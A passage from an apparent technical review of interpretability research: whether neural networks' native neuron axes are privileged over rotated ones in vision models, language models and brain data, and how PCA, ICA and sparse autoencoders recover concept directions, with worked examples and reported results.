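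If one reorders the neurons of two networks to match and then averages their weights, wider networks lose less accuracy. Other researchers had taken this as a sign that neurons converge in wide networks. But Brown and colleagues found that wider networks also lose less accuracy without any reordering, and even when one of the two networks is random. Wide networks apparently withstand noise better, whether or not their neurons match.

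The two sets of findings are compatible if shared axes are more common than chance but far from universal. Khosla and Williams compared native axes with rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues compared networks of different widths and at different stages of training, without a rotated control. One possible explanation for the result with untrained networks is that their activations vary along fewer directions, which makes good matches easy in any basis. Training could then lower the matching score while increasing the native axes' advantage over rotated ones. Experiments on language models, described below, show this pattern, but nobody seems to have checked for it in Brown and colleagues' networks.

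Brown and colleagues also found that neurons in two networks match better when the networks share their early layers. They trained one network, copied its first few blocks into a second, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise the matching in the later layers significantly, both in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and in a vision transformer. The axes of later layers may therefore depend heavily on those of the early layers, which are partly arbitrary.

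Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, asked whether some axes work better than others. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. Whichever layer they pushed, the networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately than those pushed away, and the difference grew with depth. They attribute this to the nonlinearity. But soft matching, which they used to measure alignment, also depends on geometry, so pushing a layer away from the reference's axes may have damaged its geometry too. Comparing against networks that keep the reference's geometry but not its axes would separate the two effects. Robinson (2025), in *What governs emergence brain like specialized neurons*, finds that specialised neurons resembling those in the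 brain depend on properties of training, and not strictly on architecture.

### Brains

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the rotation test to brain recordings. They report that axes are consistent between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that the native axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages. The full paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues, it shows that the native axes of sensory cortex and of vision and hearing networks give an alignment fairly close to the best that any rotation can achieve.

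The axes in many of these comparisons are voxels, small blocks of tissue in a brain scan that each contain a great many neurons. A match between voxels shows that small regions respond similarly in different people, which is a weaker result than a match between individual neurons.

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* seems to point the other way. It reports that most of the dimensions people's visual cortices share appear only after a separate rotation for each person. Without the rotations, only the leading part of the spectrum lined up. However, this comparison aligned brains by anatomical position, so it would miss voxels that have the same responses in two people but sit in slightly different places. Axis-by-axis matching would find them. The result is therefore good evidence that much shared information is spread out, but weaker evidence that individual response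 patterns do not recur. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* likewise finds dimensions that diverse vision networks share with the human brain, without requiring them to lie along the native axes of any network or brain.

The choice of measure also affects which artificial network looks most like the brain. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with scans of people viewing 1,000 photographs. The models scored almost equally under linear regression. Under soft matching, convolutional networks were closer than transformers to the ventral stream, the part of visual cortex associated with recognising objects. Part of this difference may come from where the activations are read. The last hidden layer of a typical convolutional network follows a ReLU, while a transformer's is usually read from the residual stream, where no nonlinearity singles out the coordinates.

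### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the same test to language models in November 2026. They studied 12 models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Nine were transformers, and three were versions of Mamba, which processes text without attention. All the activations came from the residual stream.

The procedure uses semi-matching:

1. Run the same sentences or words through the model and record its coordinates and the values of a target, such as another model's coordinates.
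2. On a training portion of the data, match each target variable to the coordinate with the highest absolute correlation.
3. Measure the correlation of each matched pair on new data, and average over the target's variables.
4. Rotate the model's axes by ten random rotations, each in ten steps from slight to complete, and repeat.
5. Use gradient descent to search for the rotation with the highest score, as a ceiling.

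The score is computed on new data, so a coordinate that matched by luck does not raise it. De Varda and colleagues also standardise every coordinate, apparently before rotating, which would stop one coordinate with very high variance from dominating all the rotated axes.

The targets were other models, human brains, and labeled linguistic features. The study compared Pythia-160M with each of the other 11 models, and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, on 627 sentences. The brain data came from scans of nine people reading the same sentences in two experiments. The study kept only the voxels that responded most reliably within the language network, a group of regions in the left hemisphere. The linguistic features included correct versus incorrect endings on invented words, grammatical versus ungrammatical sentences, and true versus false categories ("caterpillars,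 and other insects" versus "caterpillars, and other gems"). They also included human ratings of 13,372 words for how strongly people perceive what each word refers to through each of six senses, and for three aspects of emotion.

| Target | Native score minus fully rotated score | Comparisons with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| brain, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
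| brain, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The average score between models was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full rotation. The two Pythia models that differed only in their seed scored higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as for other pairs. Sharing an architecture therefore seems to make the geometry more similar without making the axes much more alike.

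For brains, the native scores were only 0.065 and 0.071, and rotation lowered them by about 17 and 27 percent. The scans are noisy, and even among the selected voxels, the average correlation between a voxel's responses in two sessions was about 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

The result of the second brain experiment also depends on whether negative correlations count as matches. When de Varda and colleagues counted only positive ones, the gap in that experiment became marginal, while their other conclusions held. They trace this change to the largest GPT-2 model, in whose later layers every coordinate moves in the same direction along one shared pattern. Rotated axes follow that pattern in both directions, so unlike the native coordinates, they can match voxels of either sign.

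De Varda and colleagues next asked how many coordinates it takes to read a feature. They standardised the coordinates, trained a linear readout on all of them and measured the kurtosis of its weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the rest. In every model, the weights were more concentrated in the native basis than after random rotation. The native basis therefore suits a probe that uses few axes better than a randomly rotated one does, although it does not give each feature its own axis. De Varda and colleagues suggest that this concentration could reduce interference between features, but they did not test this.

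### How the gap grows during training

De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training to find out when the axes become special. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and the two in each pair differed only in random seed and data order. The gap between native and rotated scores averaged 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, and 0.014 by the end. Most of the growth came after about 60 billion tokens, and the gap was still increasing at the last checkpoint.

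In the four larger sizes, the native, rotated and best-rotation matching scores all peaked within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. The gap between native and rotated axes kept growing slowly throughout training, so trained networks can have a low matching score even as their basis becomes more privileged. In the two largest models, RSA also rose throughout training, which means their overall geometry became more alike even while their matching scores fell.

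### A small gap and a distant ceiling

A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7 percent of the variance in the matched coordinate, and a correlation of 0.25 for about 6 percent. If the 768 coordinates in the smallest models varied independently and equally, the best match for a randomly rotated axis would have a correlation of only about 0.12, even between two copies of one model. Most of the score in either basis must therefore come from variation that many axes share.

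The gap is too consistent to be an accident of sampling. It was positive on average for all eight targets at each of the four depths that de Varda and colleagues examined, and statistically significant in 28 of those 32 cases. It was also positive for each of 12 kinds of grammatical error, and significant for eight of them. The 12 comparisons between models all involve Pythia-160M, so they are not independent, but the pairs of Pythia models of other sizes also show a gap.

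The best rotation did better than the native basis for every model and every target, usually by far more than the native basis beat a random one. The margin was smallest for brains. Across all voxels in the language network, the scores in the two experiments were:

| | Random rotation | Native basis | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 sentences | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 sentences | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

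Here the native basis is about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation found. The search for that rotation started from the native basis and may not have reached the true optimum, so the real fraction could be smaller.

For the linguistic features, one rotation fitted to all the tasks together scored between 0.58 and 0.78, almost the same as separate rotations for each task, so separate rotations do not explain the high ceiling. But the tasks contain only 23 target variables, and the smallest models have 768 coordinates, so one rotation has ample room to give each variable a good axis. The result does not show that a single rotation would give every concept in the model its own axis.

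De Varda and colleagues call the native axes "partially canonical", which fits the evidence. Inspecting a native coordinate reveals slightly more on average than inspecting a random direction, but a direction fitted to the concept usually reveals much more. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language models fall further short of the ceiling than vision networks because a language model must use the same state for grammar, meaning and reasoning. Where the activations were read could also contribute, since the convolutional networks have ReLUs acting on their neurons.

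Superposition may also lower scores, because two networks can share many features and still pack them into their neurons differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that superposition can hide alignment between networks in this way.

### Why hard tasks could force neurons to match

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that under certain conditions, neurons in separate networks have to match. The idea, which goes back to Cao and Yamins, is that a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, so two networks that solve the hard task are more likely to be alike.

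They distinguish two kinds of alignment between the values that enter a layer's nonlinearity in two networks. The networks are weakly aligned if multiplying one network's values by an invertible matrix and adding a constant gives the other's values for every input. They are strongly aligned if each coordinate of one network is a rescaled copy of a coordinate of the other. Rotated copies of a network are weakly aligned but usually not strongly aligned.

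Their main theorem has three premises:

1. **Elementwise nonlinearity.** Each layer applies a ReLU, or a smoothed version called softplus, to every coordinate separately.
2. **Weak alignment on both sides.** The networks are weakly aligned at this layer and at the next one.
3. **Used coordinates.** The task depends on the nonlinearity at each coordinate. With a ReLU, this means that the value is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and that the next layer gives the neuron a nonzero weight.

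It follows that every used coordinate in one network has a strongly aligned partner in the other. Suppose network 1 applies its ReLUs to *z*₁ and *z*₂, and network 2 applies them to the rotated values (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2. As the input moves from (−0.1, 1) to (0.1, 1), *z*₁ changes sign, so its neuron in network 1 switches on and the slope of the next layer's response changes. In network 2, both rotated values stay positive, so the response remains a straight line. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant cannot bend a straight line, so the networks are not weakly aligned at the next layer, which contradicts the second premise. The bends must therefore occur in the same places in both networks, which requires their axes to agree.

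The task's difficulty determines how many coordinates this covers. Yamins and Nayebi define *m* as the smallest number of used coordinates with which any network of the given architecture can solve the task to a chosen accuracy. In a layer with *d* coordinates, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of them must match. For example, if a task needs 80 used neurons in a layer of 100, at least 80 percent of the layer's neurons must match.

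Weak alignment is never exact in practice. A second theorem allows for small errors and guarantees that the required coordinates approximately match as those errors shrink. Its constants depend on the architecture, and Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated them for any standard network.

The main theorem also assumes that the networks' hidden layers are weakly aligned. To explain why they should be, Yamins and Nayebi prove what they call the zippering theorem, which works backwards from weak alignment at the last layer alone to derive strong alignment at each earlier layer. The theorem requires the networks to be minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units. There are exceptions, but they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Training does not pick weights uniformly from that space, so the theorem also assumes that training does not favor the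 exceptions.

The error-tolerant version of the zippering theorem may be weak for deep networks. Each layer has a constant, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the product of the squares of these constants. If the constant were 2 in each of ten layers, the product would be about a million, so even a tiny mismatch at the output could leave the early layers with no useful guarantee.

Minimality is the premise most open to doubt. Yamins and Nayebi expect real networks to use a moderate or high share of their coordinates, and argue that a large total number of weights does not mean that every layer has more neurons than it needs. But nobody has measured that share, which would require pruning layers or retraining them at smaller widths. A ResNet20 widened 32 times probably has many neurons that the task does not need, in which case the theorem guarantees few matches. Brown and colleagues'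 results are therefore not a counterexample, but they suggest that the conditions for nearly complete matching are rare in ordinary wide networks.

### Why the theorem leaves out the residual stream

The bends that identify an axis come from a nonlinearity acting on that axis alone. In a transformer, they occur at the MLP neurons. Rotating the residual stream and its surrounding weights together leaves every bend where it was, so the argument gives no reason to favor the stream's native coordinates. Yamins and Nayebi prove strong alignment for MLP neurons and a corresponding result for attention heads, but only weak alignment for the residual stream. They argue that this explains why Kapoor and colleagues (2025), who matched coordinates of the residual stream, failed to find privileged axes in vision transformers.

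De Varda and colleagues found their small gap between native and rotated axes in the residual stream. The theorem does not rule this out, because it gives only sufficient conditions for axes to match. The gap must then have a cause the theorem does not cover, perhaps the Adam optimizer, which may let coordinates respond like a few MLP neurons that recur across networks. One could test this by scoring the MLP neurons and residual stream coordinates of the same models with the same matching procedure. The neurons should show a much larger gap, and the coordinates that match best should be those that draw on only a few neurons.

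## Principal and independent components

For every model and target they tested, de Varda and colleagues found a rotation that did better than the native axes, but they needed the target's values to find it. Principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) look for better axes using only the activations. PCA chooses directions by how widely the activations spread along them, and ICA by the shape of that spread. The earlier example of two independent concepts, A and B, each present in 10 percent of inputs, shows how much this difference matters.

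### How PCA chooses axes

PCA has three steps:

1. Subtract the average activation vector from every activation vector.
2. Compute the covariance matrix *C*, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *C*, which are perpendicular, and sort them by eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its eigenvector.

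In the example, A and B each have variance 0.09 and their covariance is zero. The variance along an axis at angle θ is therefore

0.09 cos² θ + 0.09 sin² θ = 0.09

This is the same for every θ, so PCA cannot distinguish the concept axes from any rotation of them. In a finite sample, small chance differences determine which axes PCA returns, and a new sample may give different ones.

If A and B keep equal variances but occur together slightly more often than chance, the eigenvectors of *C* lie at exactly 45 degrees to the concept axes, however small the correlation. PCA then reliably returns *u* and *v*, the most mixed axes possible.

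PCA does separate the concepts if they are uncorrelated, have perpendicular directions and differ in variance. If B is present in 20 percent of inputs instead of 10, its variance is 0.16, and PCA returns B's axis first and A's second. But concept directions need not be perpendicular. If A and B again have equal variance but their directions are 60 degrees apart, the first principal component lies midway between them and measures A + B, while the second measures A − B.

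Ranking by variance also puts rare concepts last. If a concept has a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent, its variance is 0.25 if it appears in half of all tokens and about 0.001 if it appears in a thousandth of them. If a network stores many rare concepts, they will fall near the end of PCA's ranking, where the variances are nearly equal and the choice of axes is therefore nearly arbitrary.

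*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) says that PCA revealed some important directions but gave monosemantic units only in cherry-picked cases. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that, in a model with 256-dimensional activations, a sparse autoencoder found separate features for two kinds of detector activity, "clean" and "auxiliary", while PCA combined the two in its tenth component.

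### How ICA chooses axes

ICA assumes that the activations are a linear mixture of independent sources, *h* = *Ms*, where *s* lists the sources and the columns of *M* are their directions. It also has three steps:

1. **Centre.** Subtract the average activation vector.
2. **Whiten.** Express the data in principal components and divide each by its standard deviation, so that the variance is 1 in every direction.
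3. **Rotate.** Find the rotation that makes the values along the axes as far from Gaussian as possible.

Whitening reduces the problem to finding a rotation. Let *K* be the whitening matrix, and let the sources have variance 1. The whitened data are *KMs*, and their covariance is (*KM*)(*KM*)ᵀ. Whitening makes this covariance the identity matrix, so *KM* is orthogonal, and the whitened data are a rotation of the sources, perhaps with a reflection.

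This also means that ICA's axes, unlike PCA's, need not be perpendicular. In the 60-degree case, whitening stretches the data until the two concept directions are perpendicular. In the original space, ICA reads A along an axis perpendicular to B's direction, and B along an axis perpendicular to A's. These two axes are not perpendicular to each other, so no rotation of the native basis could produce both.

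Excess kurtosis is one way to measure the distance from a Gaussian. Let *a* and *b* be the two concepts after centring and scaling to variance 1, each with excess kurtosis κ. An axis at angle θ has the value *a* cos θ + *b* sin θ. Because *a* and *b* are independent and average zero, the terms with odd powers vanish from the average fourth power, which leaves

(κ + 3) cos⁴ θ + 6 cos² θ sin² θ + (κ + 3) sin⁴ θ

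The terms without κ add up to 3(cos² θ + sin² θ)², which is 3. Subtracting 3 gives an excess kurtosis of κ(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ). For a concept present in 10 percent of inputs, κ = 5.11.

| Angle from the concept axes | Variance, which PCA uses | Excess kurtosis, which ICA can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.09 | 5.11 |
| 15° | 0.09 | 4.47 |
| 30° | 0.09 | 3.19 |
| 45° | 0.09 | 2.56 |

The excess kurtosis is highest on the concept axes, so ICA can find the rotation that PCA cannot.

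The standard algorithm, FastICA, finds it by repeated updates. In the version based on kurtosis, it takes a trial axis *w* in the whitened space, replaces it with

average of *z*(*w*ᵀ*z*)³ − 3*w*

where *z* is a whitened activation vector, and rescales the result to unit length. In the example, this formula gives κ*w*₁³ and κ*w*₂³, so each update cubes the coordinates of the trial axis. A trial axis 20 degrees from A's axis is about 2.8 degrees away after one update and less than 0.01 degrees away after two.

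### When the rotation stays undetermined

If both sources are Gaussian, κ is zero and so is the excess kurtosis at every angle. No other statistic can identify the right rotation either, because a whitened Gaussian cloud is round and rotating it does not change its distribution. ICA still works with one Gaussian source, because the non-Gaussian sources determine the remaining axis, but with two or more it cannot determine the rotation among them.

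Kurtosis can't distinguish the concept axes from other directions when two concepts are each present in about 21 percent of inputs, because excess kurtosis is then zero at every angle, although neither concept is Gaussian. For concepts present in half of all inputs, excess kurtosis is negative and lowest on the concept axes. ICA therefore maximizes the distance from a Gaussian, whether excess kurtosis is positive or negative. Many implementations replace the fourth power with a function such as log cosh, which is less sensitive to a few very large values.

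Even with non-Gaussian sources, ICA does not determine the sign, scale or order of the axes, so a concept may appear on the negative side of its component.

Barez and colleagues question whether neural activations meet ICA's assumptions. Under superposition, classical ICA can't give each concept its own component, and concepts may also depend on one another. Whitening forces the components to be uncorrelated, so they can't all exactly match concepts that are correlated. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.5, two uncorrelated axes can match them with an average correlation of at most 0.97. If the concepts have a correlation of 0.8, the maximum is 0.89. Moderate dependence can therefore still leave the axes close to the concepts, provided ICA finds the right rotation.

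Results for word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words, are encouraging. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) found that a few interpretable ICA axes can describe each embedding, and that the axes stay consistent across languages, embedding algorithms, and even words and images. PCA could not have found these axes, because they depend only on the structure left after whitening. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) reports that the components are only approximately independent and that pairs with strong remaining dependence tend to be related in meaning, so the axes can be useful even where the independence assumption fails.

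### When training itself puts concepts on single axes

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training fixes a network's axes, so that no search for them is needed. In their model, hidden variables called latents stand for concepts and generate the inputs. The network learns to predict class labels by applying a linear readout and a softmax to its activations. The labels depend on the latents only through a set of independent weighted sums, and Zhou and Klindt call the number of these sums the effective dimension.

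If the layer has at least as many neurons as the effective dimension, then in any network with the lowest possible loss, the part of the activation vector that affects the predictions is a linear function of the latents, though each neuron may still mix several of them. If the layer has fewer neurons, the best network is generally non-linear in the latents, and a linear change of axes may not recover them.

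A further theorem gives conditions under which each neuron carries exactly one latent:

- **Latents.** They are never negative. Within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions, so small values are common and large ones rare. The classes are equally common and have equal entropy.
- **Capacity.** The layer has exactly as many neurons as there are latents, and the labels depend on all of them.
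- **Non-negative neurons.** Activations are never negative, as after a ReLU.
- **Low energy.** Among the networks with the lowest loss and a given total variance within classes, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation.

The two-concept example shows why these conditions favor pure neurons, although its concepts are binary and it has no classes. With one neuron for A and one for B, the average squared length of the activation vector is 0.2. If the neurons instead carry A + B/2 and A/2 + B, scaled down to keep the total variance unchanged, the average rises to 0.216, because a mixed neuron is especially active when both concepts are present. The axes *u* and *v* would keep the average at 0.2, since rotation preserves length, but *v* takes negative values. Non-negativity therefore rules out such rotations, and the energy condition penalizes the remaining mixtures,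 such as A + B/2 and A/2 + B.

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem on networks with five latents and five ReLU neurons. They measured purity by the mean correlation coefficient, matching each latent to one neuron. Without weight decay, which penalises large weights, only three of ten networks reached 0.9 within a million training steps, but all ten did with the strongest weight decay they tried. The result held when the latents were moderately dependent, but when each latent's sign was flipped at random half the time, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.05.

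Real networks probably violate at least the capacity condition. But Zhou and Klindt prove that latents may be recoverable even when they outnumber neurons, if few are active at once. Suppose at most *k* are active, and the learned mapping sends no nonzero combination of up to 2*k* latents to zero. Two different inputs to the mapping, each with at most *k* active latents, differ by such a combination, so they cannot produce the same activations. The true latent values are therefore the only ones with at most *k* active that can explain a given activation vector.

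In a test with 16 latents and eight dimensions, a linear readout recovered only about half of the latents' variance, while a sparse decoder given the mapping recovered nearly all of it. A sparse dictionary that learned the mapping from activations alone scored about 0.86 when one latent was active at a time, and noticeably lower when two or three were. Sparse methods can therefore in principle recover many more latents than PCA or classical ICA, but learning the right dictionary is harder than decoding with one that is already known.

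### The 2023 comparison

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison of these methods on a language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They compared five sets of directions in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 coordinates: the native coordinates, random directions, PCA, ICA, and a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features.

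They scored 150 directions of each kind with the original, correlation-based version of auto-interpretability scoring, using 64-token passages from 50,000 lines of web text. GPT-4 wrote each explanation from five of the 20 passages with the highest activations. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations in five other highly activating passages and five random ones.

The dictionary features scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. They were comparable to ICA in layer 4 and barely better than the other methods in the final layer. The dictionary's scores were also uneven, with the first five features in layer 1 scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. ICA was the best of the other four methods, and the native coordinates did no better than random directions.

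ICA did worse on MLP activations. In an earlier run of the project, on one MLP layer of the same model, neither PCA nor ICA components were easier to explain than neurons overall. The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components tended to be easy to explain, but the later ones were no better than neurons, which would be expected if their variances are too similar to fix their directions. The ICA in that run used only about 65,000 activation vectors, or 32 per dimension, which is very few for estimating the shape of a distribution. The evidence that PCA and ICA are no better than neurons is therefore limited to this MLP layer, and it is weaker for ICA than for PCA.

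A dictionary feature is inactive below a threshold, while a principal component is nonzero on almost every input. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this difference made the comparison unfair. On each input, they counted only the largest PCA or ICA values as active, keeping as many as the dictionary had active features on average. The difference explained only a small part of the dictionary's lead.

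The mix of test passages matters more. Some residual stream coordinates stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. An explanation like "numbers and lists" then gives a good correlation overall because it separates the highly activating passages from the random ones, even though it doesn't predict which tokens within a passage have the highest values. In the project's earlier run, with the same model and axes throughout, the native coordinates in one residual layer scored as high as the dictionary features on the mixed set, but lower on the highly activating passages alone and on the random passages alone.

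Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ICA did comparatively well because it finds non-Gaussian directions, which are more likely to carry a single concept. But across their dictionary features, kurtosis correlated only weakly with the interpretability score. They report the correlation as 0.24 in one place and 0.15 in another.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (*The Knowledge Microscope*, 2025) obtained a similar ranking on the MLP activations of two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using sentences that state facts. In the 9B model, dictionary features had an average auto-interpretability score of about 0.64, roughly twice that of ICA, the best alternative. In the 2B model, dictionary features scored 0.71 standard deviations higher than ICA, 1.29 higher than PCA and 1.64 higher than random directions.

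Their description of ICA raises doubts, though, because it lists four times as many components as the layer has neurons, which ordinary FastICA cannot produce. They also used the cubic version of FastICA, which is the most sensitive to extreme values. The experiment is therefore better evidence that dictionaries beat this version of ICA than that they beat ICA in general.

Neither PCA nor ICA has been a clear success in image networks. Klindt and colleagues scored directions by how similar the images that activated them most were to each other. The clustering directions that scored higher than the neurons also scored higher than the PCA and ICA directions.

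### The reply from ICA Lens

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that the earlier work underestimated ICA because it used an unoptimised version of FastICA that is brittle on language model activations. They identify two problems.

Extreme activation vectors can dominate whitening, which depends on the covariance matrix. A vector 30 times as long as the others counts 900 times as much in that matrix. Liu and Han therefore divide every activation vector by its length before centring.

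The second is the stopping rule. FastICA normally accepts a result only when every axis has stopped moving, so a few unstable axes out of hundreds can make it reject a whole layer. When a layer fails this test, Liu and Han accept it if 95 percent of the axes have settled, and they mark the others as unstable. If fewer have settled, they halve the number of components and try again.

They tried both changes on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, with a million activation vectors per layer:

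| Activation vectors | Layers accepted when every axis must settle | Layers accepted when 95 percent is enough |
|---|---|---|
| original lengths | 2 | 6 |
| equal lengths | 8 | 10 |

Given these numbers, the ICA in the 2023 comparison plausibly had not converged either, but Liu and Han did not repeat that comparison. They used different models and did not compute auto-interpretability scores, so it is unknown how much the new procedure would have changed the ranking.

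Convergence also does not show that the axes are right. With only 1,000 normalised activation vectors for 768 dimensions, FastICA converged in nine of the 12 layers under the strict rule, one more than with a million vectors. With so few points in so many dimensions, many directions look non-Gaussian by chance, and the algorithm can converge on those as easily as on real ones.

Liu and Han also confirmed that their ICA components have unusually high excess kurtosis. In GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, random directions had excess kurtosis close to zero, the directions of public sparse dictionaries had more, and ICA components had the most. ICA's objective explains its high kurtosis, but the dictionaries' higher kurtosis than random directions is more informative, because nobody trained them to find heavy tails.

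Components with high kurtosis seem to respond to simpler patterns. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs before it responds as it does in full context. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A component for the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298, while one for language about video games had 31. A component for a single word is easy to explain, so part of the link between kurtosis and interpretability may reflect simplicity rather than purity.

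### An audit without a control

Liu and Han drew 50 components at random from each of the three models to test whether people could interpret them. Expert annotators examined the side of each component with the strongest activation, proposed a label and tested it on sentences they wrote themselves. For example, replacing "after" with "when" in one sentence changed the value of the "after" component from −22.4 to −1.0.

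| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| all three | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

A second expert then tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new sentences and found 121 supported and six partly supported. This expert saw the original labels first, which makes agreement more likely.

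The annotators labeled only ICA components and did not apply the same procedure to native coordinates, random directions, principal components or dictionary features. The audit therefore shows that people can describe most ICA components, but not that ICA made them easier to describe than other axes. This gap is serious because, with BERT, both annotators found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, close to the 85 percent of ICA components with high-confidence labels. However, Liu and Han's annotators had to predict which new sentences would activate a component, and a random direction might well fail such a test.

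The published labels contain a hint that it would. Eight of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1 or less, which makes them resemble random directions. None received a high-confidence label; five were unclear and three had low confidence. But eight is a small number, and the annotators' software displayed each component's kurtosis, which could have influenced their judgment. A better test would mix ICA components with random directions and native coordinates, and hide from the annotators which was which.

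### ICA against PCA and sparse dictionaries

Liu and Han's other main test does include rival methods. They used the sparse probing task from SAEBench, averaged the results over eight data sets and two layers per model, and split each ICA and PCA axis into positive and negative halves.

ICA was consistently better than PCA. It was also competitive with the public sparse dictionaries, even though it has far fewer directions to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 residual stream coordinates, so ICA gives at most 4,608 half-axes, compared with about 16,000 features in the public dictionary. Smaller dictionaries for the same model did worse than ICA.

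ICA components only partly match the dictionary's features. Liu and Han compared each component with the closest dictionary direction. Among the 50 audited components in each model, the median cosine was between 0.42 and 0.44, and some components had no close counterpart. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best of 30,000 random directions would reach only about 0.16, so the two methods overlap much more than they would by chance, but they often give different directions for the same concept.

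ICA's advantage over PCA is good evidence that the shape of a distribution is a better guide to concepts than its variance. Sparse probing mainly measures completeness, though, so a high score does not show that the axes are pure. Liu and Han also did not test the native coordinates or a random rotation. The most informative control would be a random rotation of the whitened activations, because ICA differs from it only in how the rotation is chosen.

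## Sparse dictionaries compared with neurons and with random controls

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid classical ICA's limit of one component per dimension by learning many more directions, most of which are inactive on any one input.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design. For each feature *i*, the encoder has a vector *e*ᵢ and a constant *b*ᵢ, from which it computes the feature's activation:

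*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *h* + *b*ᵢ)

A negative constant acts as a threshold, so the feature stays at zero until the activation vector *h* lies far enough along *e*ᵢ. The decoder has a vector *d*ᵢ for each feature and one constant vector *c*, and rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

*ĥ* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training minimises the average over many inputs of

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + *f*₂|*d*₂| + …)

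The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the lengths |*d*ᵢ| in the second term, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The penalty also makes activations too small. If a feature with a unit-length decoder vector should have the value 1, the loss is lowest when its value is 1 − λ/2. Some newer designs therefore enforce sparsity directly. TopK keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, and BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

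A feature's encoder vector and threshold determine when it is active, and its decoder vector determines what it adds to the reconstruction. The two vectors can point in quite different directions. Zhang and Wang explain that activation vectors cluster around an average direction, and an encoder vector close to that direction would make its feature active on almost every input. Encoder vectors therefore tend to be nearly perpendicular to the average direction. A feature's purity depends on its encoder vector and threshold, yet many studies compare features by their decoder vectors.

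### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose three concepts, each either absent or present with strength 1, have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If positive and negative values both count as responses, an axis does not respond to a concept only when it is perpendicular to that concept's direction. No axis in the plane is perpendicular to two of these directions, so every axis responds to at least two of the three concepts.

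A dictionary can do better. Give it three features whose encoder and decoder vectors are the three concept directions, with all constants at zero.

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Before the ReLU | Feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the ReLU removes the negative overlaps and the features separate the concepts exactly. When two are present, the right features are active but only at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and no feature is active. If each concept is present independently in 10 percent of inputs, about 90 percent of the inputs that contain any concept contain exactly one, so the dictionary is usually right.

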